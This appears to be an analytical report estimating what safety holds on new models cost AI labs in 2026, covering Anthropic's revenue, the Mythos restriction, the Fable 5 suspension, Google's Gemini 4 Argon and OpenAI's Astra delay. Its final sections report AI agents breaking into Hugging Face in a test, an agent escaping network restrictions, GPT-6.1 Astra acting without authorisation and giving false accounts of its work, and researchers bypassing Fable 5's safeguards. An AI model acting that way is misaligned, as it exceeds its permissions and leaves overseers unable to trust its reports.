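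So far open models have taken a large share of usage and a much smaller share of revenue, but they push prices down for everyone. The average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September, according to Fortune (2026). Closed models from newer competitors also push prices down. Big Technology counted three cheap, capable models released within eight days in July, by Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot.

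Falling prices make long delays more expensive. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If a lab's model only matched the best on sale, a four-month delay would leave it competing with open models of similar ability, which can be much cheaper. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. A lab whose model is well ahead of all others has longer, because the four months start when another company releases something as good. A delay of a few weeks uses up much less of the time in which the lab can charge a high price.

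### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI also found that the lead in model capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The lead in spending and adoption changed much less often. OpenRouter's users spent more on Anthropic than on OpenAI in every week from about March 2024 to September 2026, and the lead in adoption among Ramp's customers changed once.

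These short leads make a delay look expensive at first. A lab that expects to lead for seven weeks but delays its model by six would lead for only one. By Fradkin's measure, customers decide within a few weeks of a launch, and many of them already have an account with a competitor. They also have more competitors to try. In October, 6.3 percent of Ramp's customers paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 points from the month before.

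But every lab regularly goes for weeks without the best model. If customers left for good each time, no lab would have kept its business through 17 changes in the lead. A safety hold puts a lab in the same position, and its next strong release gives customers a reason to return. Retool switched back and forth between the two labs at the start of 2026 before settling mostly on OpenAI. Google is the best example of a late lab that recovered. Developers on OpenRouter moved to its Gemini 4 models within weeks of getting them, despite the failure of Gemini 3.5 Pro.

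Evidence that customers return is weaker than evidence that they leave. Anthropic regained the lead on Ramp within days in September, but by the end of November it had not recovered its three-quarters share on OpenRouter. Technology companies, which switch easily, are also overrepresented on both platforms. Investors told Reuters that replacing an established supplier at a large company takes time.

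A survey by the news site VentureBeat supports the investors' view. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports answers from people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the past year, 47 percent of their companies had replaced the model inside an application already in use. Of those, 70 percent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36 percent that needed more than a month, and only 13 percent found the change almost effortless. The question did not separate moves to another lab from upgrades within the same lab, which are probably easier.

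Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between the two labs minimal, but it is referring to programming tools, which an engineer can switch the same day. Most of the money is now in those tools. Customer service's share of the spending Ramp can classify grew from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, and companies often build customer service models into their own software. If replacing such a model takes more than a month, a six-week delay by the supplier gives a company little reason to switch. A company that does leave would be slow to return because it would have to do the same work again.

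## What a six-week delay would cost Anthropic in revenue

A six-week delay to a new model would probably cost Anthropic between $0.9 billion and $2.75 billion in a quarter like the third of 2026, when its revenue was $17.0 billion. The range is wide because the cost depends on how fast Anthropic would otherwise have grown, and its growth changed a lot during the year. Six weeks is a realistic length, since on November 30 Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least that long, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

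### Revenue and growth in 2026

The accounts in Anthropic's first IPO filing ran to the end of June. An amendment a week later added the third quarter, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the exact figures. The table's figure for the first quarter of 2026 is first-half revenue minus second-quarter revenue, and its figure for the last quarter of 2025 is that year's revenue minus revenue for the other three quarters.

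| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | |
| Q4 2025 | $2.05bn | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | 47% |

Many reports gave Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth as 45 percent. That rate came from a preliminary revenue figure of $16.8 billion, which *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in mid-October.

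Anthropic's monthly growth slowed even more sharply, from 88 percent in February to 4 percent in September, according to calculations by Henry Blodget, who became known as an analyst during the dotcom bubble (The Irish Times, 2026). The 4 percent figure is consistent with other evidence. Reuters reported a run rate of more than $65 billion at the end of July, or about $5.4 billion a month. If Anthropic earned that much in July, it must have earned about $11.5 billion in August and September together, which implies growth of roughly 4 percent a month.

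The Irish Times reported that pay-per-use brought in 83 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue, slightly more than the 80 percent in other reports. Most of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times what it had been a year before, so those customers probably accounted for nearly three quarters of it. A delay would therefore reduce Anthropic's revenue mainly by slowing the growth of existing accounts.

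If growth stays at September's pace of 4 percent a month, or 60 percent a year, retention would fall from 900 percent to 160 percent at most. In June, PitchBook (2026) estimated retention at 140 percent, with an upper bound of 170 percent. That was far too low at the time but close to what a year of slow growth would produce. Lower retention would make losing a customer less costly. A business that spends $1 million this year would spend $9 million next year at 900 percent retention, but $1.6 million at 160 percent.

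### The most a delay could cost

More than 80 percent of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. The highest estimate of the cost of a delay assumes that all of those sales disappear for six weeks of a 13-week quarter. In billions of dollars:

$$16.96 \times \frac{6}{13} \times 0.8 \approx 6.3$$

A six-week delay could cost Anthropic $6.3 billion, or 37 percent of the quarter's revenue, only if it took every recent model off the market and the customers who had been using them bought nothing instead.

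A delay holds back one new model while the other recent ones stay on sale. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and began releasing the Claude 5.5 models in late September. It released Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anyone waiting for a delayed model that autumn could have used several others, all under six months old.

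Customers can also keep using older models during a delay. Most buyers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Fradkin's data had been using the previous Sonnet and would presumably have kept paying for it. When Anthropic releases a better model at the same price, these customers switch and their spending counts as new-model revenue, but Anthropic earns little more from them than before. The 80 percent therefore mostly measures how quickly customers upgrade. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many would have kept using an older model just as much, but if nine in ten would have, the loss falls from $6.3 billion to $0.6 billion.

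For a while, an older model may earn more than its replacement would have. Anthropic told investors that a model it launched in September completed tasks 40 percent more cheaply than its predecessor. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts that came with new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Delaying a cheaper model postpones some of that loss, but it also postpones the extra use that lower prices attract, which Anthropic expects to be worth more than the lost revenue.

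### If growth pauses for six weeks

It is more realistic to assume that customers stay and spend as much as before, but that revenue stops growing until the new model comes out. Revenue then follows the path it would have taken anyway, six weeks late. If $R$ is a quarter's revenue without the delay and $G$ is the factor by which revenue grows each quarter, the loss $L$ in a full quarter after the delay is

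$$L = R\left(1 - G^{-6/13}\right)$$

With the third quarter's growth of 47 percent, $G$ is 1.467 and the second term in the brackets is 0.838. The delay would therefore lower revenue by 16 percent, a loss of $2.75 billion in a quarter of $16.96 billion. September's pace was 4 percent a month. Six weeks is 1.38 months, and 1.04 to the power of −1.38 is 0.947, so at that pace the delay would lower revenue by 5 percent, a loss of $0.9 billion.

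| Growth without the delay | Revenue lost | Loss in a $16.96bn quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 144% a quarter (as in Q2 2026) | 34% | $5.7bn |
| 47% a quarter (as in Q3 2026) | 16% | $2.75bn |
| 4% a month (as in September 2026) | 5% | $0.9bn |

The loss is smaller in the quarter of the delay because revenue falls behind gradually. If the delay began on the first day of a quarter with 47 percent growth, Anthropic would lose 13 percent of that quarter's revenue, about $2.2 billion.

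These estimates assume that growth stops completely, which makes them too high, because Anthropic would keep winning customers and work with its existing models. They also assume that no customers leave, which makes them too low. The two errors may roughly cancel out in a short delay, but in a long one the error from ignoring departures would probably grow faster.

If the delay only shifts Anthropic's revenue path back by six weeks, the loss recurs every quarter for as long as revenue keeps growing, but it shrinks as growth slows. Once revenue levels off, the loss ends, even if Anthropic never makes up the lost weeks, because revenue is the same as it was six weeks earlier. If customers leave for good during those weeks, revenue levels off lower than it would have.

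### Computing contracts

By November 10 Anthropic had signed contracts and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 30, 2027. That averages $8.2 billion every six weeks, slightly more than the $7.8 billion in revenue Anthropic makes in six weeks at its third-quarter pace.

Anthropic has to pay for much of its contracted computing power even if it doesn't use it. The minimum payments are $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), and about $121.3 billion to Google, according to Rijo's account of the amended filing. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, but from early 2027 either company can end those agreements with 90 days' notice, The Indian Express (2026) reported.

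Anthropic owes the $8.2 billion whether or not it delays a model, so most of any lost revenue would be lost profit. Some costs do fall with sales, such as the fees Anthropic pays to cloud companies that resell Claude and to other sales partners. These fees came to at least $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about 17 cents for every dollar of Anthropic's total revenue. If revenue had been $2.75 billion lower, Anthropic would have saved roughly $0.45 billion in fees and been $2.3 billion worse off, and its third-quarter operating loss would have been about $2.9 billion instead of $567 million.

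Anthropic might also save on computing that it rents at short notice. It spent $5.0 billion on this in the third quarter, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. If a delay held demand down, Anthropic could let some of the most expensive contracts lapse, though the saving would depend on when they end. It could also use the spare capacity for research or safety testing.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and it expected another $84.6 billion from its IPO and a concurrent private share sale. Together, these would cover more than three years of payments at the level due in the next year.

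A long slowdown would be much more dangerous to Anthropic than a six-week delay. Under contracts it has signed, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. That is more than the roughly $68 billion it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace, and it also has to pay staff and partners. Its managers therefore have reason to worry about anything that might slow growth, even a delay that would cost little by itself.

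### Which estimate fits the record

The record suggests that delaying an ordinary new model in a period like the autumn of 2026 would cost an amount near the bottom of the range. Growth was already slow then, so there was less to lose. Earlier in the year, revenue grew 144 percent in a quarter when Anthropic was withholding Mythos, its strongest model, from most customers. The five months without a new Opus in early 2025 did not visibly slow growth either.

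September may have been unusually weak, though. Anthropic mentions seasonal effects in the filing, and Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the last quarter. The Irish Times is sceptical of the seasonal explanation because such effects usually appear in mature businesses, not in one growing this fast. If growth returned to 10 percent a month, a six-week delay would cost 12 percent of the quarter's revenue, or $2.1 billion out of $16.96 billion.

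A breakthrough model would be more expensive to delay. According to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic listed Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, among the reasons its quarterly revenue growth rose from 48 to 132 percent. At 48 percent growth, revenue in the first quarter of 2026 would have been about $3.0 billion instead of $4.7 billion. Suppose that Opus 4.5 accounts for the whole $1.7 billion difference, and that this extra revenue grew steadily from zero at the start of January. With a six-week delay, it would have had only seven of the quarter's 13 weeks to grow, and would have reached (7/13)², or 29 percent, of its actual total. Anthropic would have lost the other 71 percent, about $1.2 billion, or a quarter of its revenue for those three months. The same share of its third-quarter revenue would be $4.2 billion.

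That calculation overstates Opus 4.5's effect, because Claude Code was growing quickly at the same time and Anthropic launched Cowork in January. It still shows that the cost depends heavily on which model is late, and that managers who believe they have a model as successful as Opus 4.5 could reasonably expect a delay to cost more than $2.75 billion.

Losing one of Anthropic's five biggest customers could also cost nearly as much as the whole six-week delay at September's growth rate, and the loss might last longer. Those five brought in about 21 percent of revenue in the third quarter, according to The Indian Express, or roughly $0.7 billion each on average. Their share was down from 36 percent in the first quarter, although each of them spent a record amount in the third.

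Matt Rogers, the chief executive of the household technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Businesses can switch to save money even if Anthropic releases its next model on time, so the cost of a delay includes only the departures that the delay causes or hastens.

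Anthropic has warned investors that it may lose revenue as it better enforces its usage policies and commercial terms. It estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking them, and it expects that share to fall. Some of this money may come back through other accounts, but the company is prepared to give up revenue comparable to the cost of a six-week delay at September's growth.

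### Repeated delays

According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warned investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't accept the same limits for the sake of safety. If every model came out later than it otherwise would have, the delays would add up.

Suppose Anthropic plans four important releases a year, and a six-week delay to each one pushes back the rest of the schedule. After a year, it is 24 weeks behind. Its revenue is then about half what it would have been if it would otherwise have grown by 47 percent a quarter, or 20 percent lower if it would have grown by 4 percent a month. These figures overstate the loss because they assume that growth depends entirely on new models, but they show why a company might accept one delay and still resist a rule that could cause several.

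Such a rule may soon apply. In the amended filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Rijo explains that meeting this definition could trigger extra safety rules. Those rules need not delay a release, particularly if Anthropic prepares for them while building the model. And if AI is speeding up its research that much, Anthropic may be able to make up six lost weeks more quickly than before.

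### Data that would narrow the range

Monthly revenue for the last quarter of 2026 would do the most to narrow the estimate, because the whole difference between $0.9 billion and $2.75 billion comes from the choice of growth rate. The space Anthropic left in its filing for October's run rate was still blank on November 2.

Sales records broken down by customer and model would show how much revenue a new release adds. If a business spent $100,000 a month on the old Opus and $110,000 a month on the new one, the release added $10,000 a month, although Anthropic would count all $110,000 as revenue from a new model. Anthropic must have these records for every customer that pays by use, so its staff could replace the assumption that growth stops completely with a measured figure.

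Retention figures would be more useful if Anthropic separated customers who left from those who spent more. Suppose ten customers each spent $100 a year ago. Retention is 900 percent whether all ten now spend $900 each or five have left and the other five spend $1,800 each. The second case would worry a company considering a delay much more.

Even after a delay, quarterly revenue alone would not show how much the delay had cost. Anthropic had reportedly projected $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and earned 6 percent more. At September's growth rate, a six-week delay would cost 5 percent of revenue, which is less than the error in that forecast.

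## Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected customers

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at hacking for general sale, and gave about 50 organisations access to it. Other customers waited about nine weeks, until June 9, for Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. Three days later the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and customers went without it for about 18 days.

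### Who had access

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Fortune learned of Mythos Preview from a data leak in March. The model could find security flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Security teams want that ability so they can fix flaws first, but criminals want it for attacks, so Anthropic offered the model only through a programme for defenders.

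Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* sets out the terms. The launch partners included large technology companies, JPMorganChase, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.8, its best model on general sale by early June. But many partners may have paid little at first, because Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free usage, equal to about 29 hours of its revenue at April's run rate.

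Tech Trenches reported that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model on the day of the announcement. Limiting access therefore probably protected Anthropic less than it had hoped from the harms of a wider release.

### What changed before June 9

On June 2 Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also said that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other lab had yet developed. Anthropic released Fable 5 one week later.

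The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the design of Fable 5 partly explains the change. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to its partners the same day. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and pass risky ones to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch.

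On June 2 Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. It seems to have settled for strong ones, setting the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. That let it sell the model much sooner, but customers had to put up with wrongly blocked requests. Mythos 5 and its successors stayed restricted through the autumn.

Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Nolan that the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place". Anthropic also had commercial reasons to release the model. It had filed confidentially for its IPO about a week earlier and had recently rented more computing power, including chips in SpaceX's data centres. These reasons don't disprove the safety explanation, but they make it hard to attribute the timing to safety work alone.

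### Growth during the hold

Anthropic (2026) announced on April 6 that its run rate had passed $30 billion, and says it passed $47 billion in May. The table also gives its run rates at the end of 2025 and the end of July. The growth rates are approximate, and the table gives ranges because Anthropic did not specify the day in May.

| Period | Run rate | Growth a month |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to April 6 | $9bn to $30bn | 46% |
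| April 6 to May | $30bn to $47bn | 31% to 73% |
| May to end of July | $47bn to $65bn | 11% to 16% |

Anthropic grew quickly before and during the public part of the hold, and much more slowly around and after the release of Fable 5. The table doesn't prove that withholding Mythos cost nothing or that releasing it did damage, because other events could also have affected growth, such as the success of Claude Code in spring and OpenAI's cheaper models in summer.

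Selling Mythos more widely might not have made Anthropic grow much faster, because the company was short of computing power. Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks deal with Google, Broadcom for TPU capacity* (2026) reported in April that the shortage had led Anthropic to cap the use of Claude Code. When every chip is busy, a company can sell a new model only by selling less of an old one. If an hour on a chip earns $4 with Opus and would earn $5 with Mythos, withholding Mythos costs $1 an hour. If the chip would otherwise be idle, withholding Mythos costs the full $5, less the electricity.

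Anthropic was still short of capacity in June. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic planned to charge subscribers extra for Fable 5 from June 23 until it had the capacity to include the model in their plans.

Judging by its run rates, Anthropic earned about $7 billion between the April announcement and June 9. If selling Mythos to everyone would have raised that by 10 percent, the nine-week delay cost $0.7 billion, less than 0.1 percent of the value investors gave the company in May. The 10 percent is a guess, and the estimate leaves out later revenue from customers Anthropic might have won and kept. Amodei complained about this second loss, saying the hold used up much of a several-month lead. The lead could have been worth far more than nine weeks of sales, but only if customers had stayed after rivals caught up.

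### Whether the restriction helped sales

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, thinks limiting the release was good for Anthropic's business. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he describes a routine of "scare, hype, release". In his account, Anthropic said the model was too dangerous, held meetings in Washington and drew alarmed press coverage, and its valuation rose sharply. Two months later, as companies began to limit their AI budgets, Anthropic added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who could pay.

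Marcus cites a precedent from 2019, when OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model as too dangerous and later released it. Several of the people involved, including Amodei and Jack Clark, went on to found Anthropic. Tech Trenches also compares the two episodes but declines to guess at motives. It notes that Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, while OpenAI's policy team, under Clark, publicly argued for withholding it.

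Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, but its run rate rose faster, from $14 billion to $47 billion. Investors paid about 27 times the run rate before the Mythos publicity and about 21 times after it. Roughly half of the increase in the run rate came before the April announcement. Such multiples usually fall as a company grows, and publicity may have kept this one from falling further, but revenue growth is enough to explain the higher valuation.

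In its announcement of the funding round, Anthropic credited the growing number of businesses that use Claude in their core operations, along with Claude Code and Cowork. It did not mention Mythos. Anthropic would probably have mentioned the model if it had been raising money on the strength of how frightening Mythos was, though investors already knew about it.

Scarcity could also have helped Anthropic by making customers want the model more. We would then expect a rush of spending when Fable 5 came out, but growth slowed, though the suspension and the new OpenAI models may have hidden a rush. Anthropic doesn't seem to have made much from charging more for a scarce model either. Mythos 5 was still restricted, yet Anthropic charged $10 and $50 per million tokens for it, 60 percent less than for Mythos Preview.

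Trust among large customers is a more plausible benefit. Banks, utilities and software suppliers that worked with Anthropic's staff on their security may have bought its other products afterwards. In May or June Anthropic released Claude Security, a product for these buyers that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. It first ran on models that anyone could buy, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* it now runs on the restricted model. Anthropic has not published sales figures for Claude Security, so it is unclear whether this was worth millions or billions.

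Marcus is right that Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are powerful enough to be dangerous. But marketing alone does not easily explain why Anthropic then kept the version without the main safeguards off general sale and attached conditions to Fable 5 that drove some customers away.

### Keeping the best model for the lab's own products

A lab could also profit from a model it never sells. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the best strategy depends on how far ahead a lab is. If one or two labs have a long lead, they should sell their models at a high markup. If several labs are equally advanced, models become cheap, and the money goes to whoever builds the best products with them. A lab with a narrow lead might do best to keep its strongest model and use it to build products that competitors can't match.

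Keeping a model in-house also prevents competitors from copying it through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic was worried enough about this to have Fable 5's classifiers flag distillation requests, along with requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and building advanced AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

Big Technology concedes that withholding models would wreck the business of selling access to them, which brings in most of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic could keep selling older models, but most of the AI spending by Ramp's customers goes to the labs' most expensive ones. Sam Altman also rejected withholding models, saying of OpenAI's technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

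The lead would also have to last long enough for the lab to build a product with the model. Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which is enough time to build a security scanner, for example. An ordinary lead of about seven weeks probably isn't enough. The argument therefore applies best to rare models that are far ahead in some valuable skill, which are also the models most likely to raise a red flag. For such a model, income from the lab's own products could offset part of the cost of a safety hold.

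### The suspension of Fable 5

On the evening of Friday, June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

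The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that even its small Haiku model could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days, including the first and last.

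The suspension is in one way a better test of what holding back a model costs than the Mythos restriction. Anthropic chose when to restrict Mythos, perhaps partly because it could afford to, but the government chose the date of the suspension, for reasons unrelated to how well Fable 5 was selling. However, Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. Anthropic also cut off all its customers at once, which left no similar group to compare them with.

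Lawyers writing in National Law Review advised businesses to find every internal tool that called Fable 5 and disable it or send its requests elsewhere. The easiest replacement was Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale at half the price per token. If Fable 5 would have brought in 10 percent of revenue at a run rate of $50 billion, it would have earned about $250 million in 18 days. If every customer fell back on Opus, Anthropic lost about $125 million, or roughly a day's revenue. If they all went to OpenAI, it lost the whole $250 million, plus whatever they later spent there.

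Nobody has published figures for how many customers did which. Anthropic's run rate kept rising through July, but OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 models were a good alternative for customers who left during the suspension. The executives who explained in Hindustan Times why they had moved to OpenAI did not mention the suspension, though it may have strengthened some companies' wish to depend less on one supplier.

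The suspension also affected subscribers, whose plans were due to include Fable 5 until June 22. They lost most of that period. When the model returned, Anthropic let them use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until July 7 and charged extra after that.

### Complaints about the guardrails

The new classifier's drawbacks continued after the suspension ended. Anthropic acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, the work its best customers pay for. Users had already complained that the original safeguards were too broad. Penn told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected errors to decrease.

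Early data showed that at least 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions ran without help from Opus, according to Nolan, but that average includes people who never ask about anything sensitive. A security team or a biology lab probably met the classifiers far more often, while paying twice the price of Opus for a model that sometimes passed requests to Opus. In some distillation cases, Anthropic at first applied safeguards without telling the user. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* reports that developers objected and that Anthropic admitted it had made the wrong tradeoff.

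The 30-day data retention rule that kept Retool from using Fable 5 caused longer-lasting trouble. Anthropic wanted the data so it could spot attacks spread over many requests, but it admitted in its June statement that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Months later, it was still preparing a system that would monitor requests on the customer's own infrastructure to make the rule compatible with contracts like Retool's.

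Anthropic had released Fable 5 as soon as it thought it could. Another month of work might have addressed these complaints by producing more precise classifiers and a solution for customers like Retool. It would also have kept the model off the market for a month while OpenAI was launching GPT-5.6.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon for a much shorter time. On September 30 it gave the model to members of its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the program as early access for high-priority defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Thirteen days later Google opened Argon to developers and to subscribers of its two main paid plans.

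Google gave reasons much like Anthropic's. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that the model could find, confirm and repair serious flaws without human help, and that Google said it needed a phased release to offer such abilities safely. Google was still adjusting the guardrails with feedback from early testers and was taking part in a voluntary US government process for pre-release access to models. It gave defenders and its own teams a version without the guardrails against hacking.

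Unlike Anthropic in April, Google announced the restriction as the first stage of a general release and named the customers who would get access next. A business that knows a model is coming can put off deciding whether to switch suppliers, so a short delay with a stated end should cost the lab less than an open-ended one. Google could also learn from the mistakes of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already sold models with similar guardrails.

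Google was catching up, so it had less of a lead to lose than Anthropic but more reason to release quickly. Argon scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*, and cost 60 percent as much per task. Until the end of November, Google charged an introductory $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of what Anthropic had charged for Fable 5 in June. The low price suggests that restricting a model is not enough to make customers want it.

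Google also used Argon internally. Its engineering teams submitted over 35 percent more code with the help of AI agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding* (2026). Help Net Security reports that Argon's agents freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres. These are Google's own claims, but a lab can get such benefits whether or not it has put a model on sale.

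The effect of a two-week hold isn't visible in Alphabet's revenue. Google surely lost more from the months of delay caused by the failure of Gemini 3.5 Pro. *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*, in The News International, reports that Google expanded Fairwind to hundreds of new partners on October 13 and kept the version with specialised hacking abilities for them. Google and Anthropic now both offer a guarded model to all paying customers and a less guarded one to customers they have vetted. As this arrangement becomes more routine, a lab should lose less by releasing to vetted customers first, because its competitors will be making their own customers wait too.

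## OpenAI delays Astra and shelves its successor

OpenAI delayed its flagship model GPT-6 Astra for a few weeks in August 2026 and began releasing it on September 3. On September 28 it cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed badly in tests of whether it did only what users had authorised. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the quarter of the delay, then stalled for two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This suggests that the delay cost OpenAI little and the shelving cost it a lot, but the evidence about the shelving is much weaker.

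### The delay to Astra

In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its strongest models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then gradually let work resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. It disclosed that pause on August 18, after it had ended.

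Astra had no part in the break-in, but on August 7 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking ability, the level above "High" in the company's safety policy. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

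| What OpenAI held back | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | after the July break-in | two weeks later |
| Astra work that missed the new security rules | August 7 | varied by project |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | by August 18 | August 28 |
| Sale of Astra | unclear | September 3 |
| Training, testing and tool use with its strongest models | after September 20 | mid-November at the latest, at least in part |
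| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

It is unclear how late Astra was. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms the Critical rating but says only that OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release over "several weeks". OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the August 7 announcement. The earlier two-week pause also covered some of Astra's training, so the delay could have been as long as six weeks.

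OpenAI also limited the release. It started with selected organisations and restricted advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. It warned other customers that safety checks might block legitimate tasks. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan got Astra in OpenAI's tools for office work and programming, but not in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, according to Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra*.

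OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models did, a cost that continues after a model goes on sale. But OpenAI would have paid much of this even if it had released Astra on time, because it needed the monitoring to train later models.

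In return, OpenAI got a model that was harder to misuse. Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor already on sale. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. However, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated attacks that nobody had authorised. OpenAI also credits long-running research for Astra's better behaviour, so it is unclear how much the extra weeks contributed.

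### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20 an agent in training, which OpenAI had meant to work offline, got around its network restrictions and used a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had added precautions. The agent was running on a research model, not on GPT-6.1 Astra, so this pause does not explain the shelving, which came three days after OpenAI reported the incident.

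GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Jain did not name the evaluations.

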